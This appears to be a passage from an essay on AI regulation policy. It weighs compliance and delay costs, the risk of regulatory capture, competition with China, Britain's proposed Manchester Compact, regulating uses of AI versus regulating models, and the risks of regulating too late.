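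Rinehart calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Officials estimated that the American reporting rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, which industry groups said was far too low. In 2018, congressional auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high. But even if The Future Society's figure were ten times too low, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend less than 0.1% of it on compliance for each model.

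The precautions could cost far more than the paperwork. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. But a rule adds only the cost of precautions that a company would not otherwise take. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the measures in a draft of the EU's code with what more than a dozen companies already do or promise to do. If the companies intended to keep those promises anyway, requiring them to do so would cost little but also add little safety.

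Delay can cost more than paperwork. The developer in the earlier example gained $50 million by releasing a model 30 days early, more than 30 times the estimated cost of the paperwork. Delay also costs the public. If a new model were worth $2 billion a month more to its users than the model they already have, a 30-day review would cost them $2 billion. The review would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than that in expected harm, for example by reducing the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A six-month review would have to reduce the chance by more than 1.2 percentage points.

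The loss from waiting also depends on how quickly people would have used the new model. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed at which people and organisations change limits the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. If an AI model designs a drug that then spends years in clinical trials, a month's delay to the model may hardly matter. Programmers can switch to a better model the same day, so they would lose the whole month, as would defenders who need the model to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

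Europe offers some evidence of delay. A commentator quoted in TechRepublic says that some companies are postponing launches there or limiting access because they aren't sure how to comply, and that start-ups without in-house lawyers struggle most. Researchers could test this by comparing when the same models become available in Europe and America, although privacy and competition laws also affect those dates. They would then need to know how often reviews found a serious problem that the developer had missed. Reviews are easier to defend if they are short and often find such problems.

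### Do rules protect the biggest companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $3 a year each and lets five firms share the $300 million. Each firm gains $60 million, so it has good reason to lobby for the rule, while few customers will spend a day fighting over $3. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

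Safety rules can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it, because much of the cost of complying is the same for every firm. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. If a law required every developer to monitor its users or be able to withdraw its model, no publisher of open-weight models could comply, however rich it was.

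Critics repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage in 2026. Karpf pointed out in September that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei proposed rules for the industry. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from those rules and doubts that officials understand AI any better than its developers, who by Amodei's own admission understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

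Amodei's latest proposals make the accusation more serious. In November he outlined a law under which the government could stop a company from training or releasing a model if the company lacked the required safeguards. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) likens this to a licence to train. Such a licence could protect whichever companies were ahead when it took effect. Anthropic already allows outside evaluators to work inside the company, so the requirement to do so would also cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

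But other parts of the plan could hurt Anthropic. A limit based on a model's abilities would bind the leading developer first, and its rivals could catch up while it waited. Amodei also wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm, and would let states add stricter rules in most areas. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would probably ask for immunity from liability and a ban on stricter state rules. A rule that benefits Anthropic may also benefit the public, just as a helmet rule benefits both hockey players and their families.

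Legislators have tried to spare small firms by setting size thresholds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. It also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. The computing threshold excludes most start-ups too, since few can spend $100 million training one model.

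Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* that start-ups nevertheless deny that the revenue thresholds spare them. They could be right if, for example, large customers demand the same documents from every supplier. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act require both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape the Act's audits.

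Thresholds can also protect people who modify open-weight models from the burden of regulation. *Defending Compute Thresholds* proposes covering a modified model only if the extra training used more than 15% as much computing as the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, that much extra training would cost over $15 million, far more than a hobbyist or a typical university department could spend. Thresholds don't help a company that wants to publish its own frontier model. If the model is dangerous enough, the rule has to burden the company, because nobody can recall the copies after publication.

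So far, the industry's influence may have made the rules weak rather than hard on newcomers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. That is consistent with capture, though the governors who rejected the stricter bills also objected to the drafting. If rules do start to shut out competitors, fewer new developers should reach the frontier, and the incumbents' prices and profits should rise. Stigler's theory also predicts that large companies would then resist any proposal to relax the rules.

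### Would China take the lead?

According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". If he is right, safety rules that slow American companies could defeat their own purpose, because a less careful foreign developer might take the lead and its models could still harm Americans. Amodei accepts much of this argument, which is one of his reasons for opposing a complete pause.

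China's best models were some months behind the leading American ones at the end of 2026. How much a rule would shorten that lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If every American model had to wait 30 days before release, the American lead in released models would shrink by one month. The loss would not grow, because developers could work on the next model during each wait. A rule that slowed American research by 10% would set developers back six months over five years, which could be the whole lead.

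American rules can also bind foreign companies that sell in the United States, much as the FAA's rules bind Airbus. The RAISE Act, for example, covers models that companies deploy in New York, wherever they trained them. Open-weight models are again the exception, because Americans can download them from abroad.

Chinese developers are regulated too. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this works much like approval before release. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. China's developers have stayed close to the frontier under these rules, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily cripple an AI industry. But officials largely check for politically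 forbidden content, and the 2023 rules exempt models not offered to the public in mainland China, so China's experience is a poor guide to what testing for catastrophic risks would cost.

The United States can also try to preserve its lead by slowing China. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while working with China on safety. Parekh describes Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, as Amodei's opponent all year on China and open-source AI. Both men's companies have a stake in the dispute, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips and Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Export controls might buy time for safety rules at home, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate.

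The United States and China have begun some cooperation. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline is easier to agree on than a slowdown because neither side has to give anything up.

**The Manchester Compact.** Britain wants a broader agreement. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global deal on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact and gave it four aims, listed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

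1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. It told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

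The aims are broad enough for most governments to accept, but the announcement doesn't explain who would inspect whom or what would happen to a country that broke its commitments. G20 agreements are not legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this but needs both the United States and China to take part. Both are G20 members, so the presidency at least gives Burnham a chance to negotiate with them together.

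An agreement between the United States and China is more likely to last if each can detect cheating, and large training runs are easier to detect than careless testing. Loss of control might be the easiest danger to address first, because neither government wants an AI system it cannot control. The case against slowing American research for long would be stronger if China refused even to share incident reports, and much weaker if it accepted inspections or if Chinese developers matched American precautions without a treaty. Neither outcome would justify leaving American models open to theft, since stealing one would give China the lead.

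### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

Many critics would rather regulate the uses of AI than the models. A hospital and a video-game studio may use the same model, but mistakes matter much more in the hospital, where regulators already know what can go wrong. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that governments cannot rely on keeping dangerous models away from people or training every model to behave well. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

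Kapoor and colleagues believe that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers in their own tests "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But they reject the assumption that AI's abilities will overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's harshest critics share this assumption with its leaders, because both groups focus on how fast the technology advances. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

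Britain is already spending on resilience. Its latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A planned law would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Better defences work against open-weight models, foreign models and attackers who don't use AI. American rules for AI developers don't affect attackers who don't use AI, and they apply to foreign models only if the company does business in the United States.

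Regulating uses of AI may cost more than regulating models, because far more firms use AI than build it. California's economists estimated that a privacy rule on risk assessments would take each affected business 120 hours in the first year. Between 13,082 and 52,326 businesses would have to comply, for a total of 1.6 million to 6.3 million hours. The proposed federal reporting rule for frontier developers would have taken 5,000 hours. Broad definitions can make the difference larger. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, reports that California's water regulator thought AB 1018 might cover Excel workbooks. He used AI models to estimate that the bill would cost $2 million to $6 million per firm, so that figure is only a rough guide, but the number of firms affected would be large on any estimate.

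Rules about use also don't cover harm that happens before a model has any customers, such as the attack on Hugging Face or the theft of an unreleased model. This is why Amodei wants developers to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is already breaking the law, so another law against that use would add little.

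Resilience would help with some of these harms, but potential victims would have to pay for it. If 6,000 hospitals each spent $200,000 on better defences against AI-assisted attacks, the total would be $1.2 billion. If five developers could prevent the same attacks by spending $20 million each on safeguards, requiring them to do so would save society $1.1 billion and put the cost on the firms that created the danger. But if attackers could easily switch to an unprotected model, the hospitals' spending would be the better choice.

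The two approaches can therefore support each other. Suppose a developer restricts a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears nine months later. The restriction has given defenders nine months to repair their systems, but if they do nothing, it has mostly postponed the attacks. If the open-weight model appears after two weeks, the restriction has achieved little, and the money would have been better spent on defence. Governments could learn which case is more common by recording how soon each dangerous ability becomes freely available. Kapoor and colleagues themselves favour a wide range of defences and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

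### The danger of acting too late

Waiting for better evidence also has risks. Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change from a toy into something far more powerful in that time. He concedes that it was difficult to design good policies before AI's most serious effects had appeared. Early regulation may therefore target the wrong thing, but delay could force a government to write its rules in the weeks after a disaster.

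A disaster creates support for action, and politicians can use that support to pass whatever proposal is ready. When the poisonings of 1937 pushed Congress to change drug law, it at least had a bill to start from. After thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress passed a costly requirement for proof that drugs work, which had little to do with that harm. If the only detailed proposals are bad ones, the resulting law is likely to be bad too.

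The suspension of Fable 5 under an export-control law was a small example of improvised AI regulation. After an AI disaster, officials might go much further, perhaps banning useful models along with dangerous ones. Companies that oppose every rule now could end up with stricter rules than those they rejected.

Early rules do less damage if lawmakers can correct them. Frazier criticises state AI laws for lacking sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and for collecting too little evidence on whether they work. An AI law could expire after three years and require officials to publish what it had cost, how long it had delayed each model, and which dangers the tests had found. However, companies might put off expensive precautions in the hope that the law would lapse. That matters little if a rule requires only incident reports, but a rule that requires years of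 investment in security may need to last longer.
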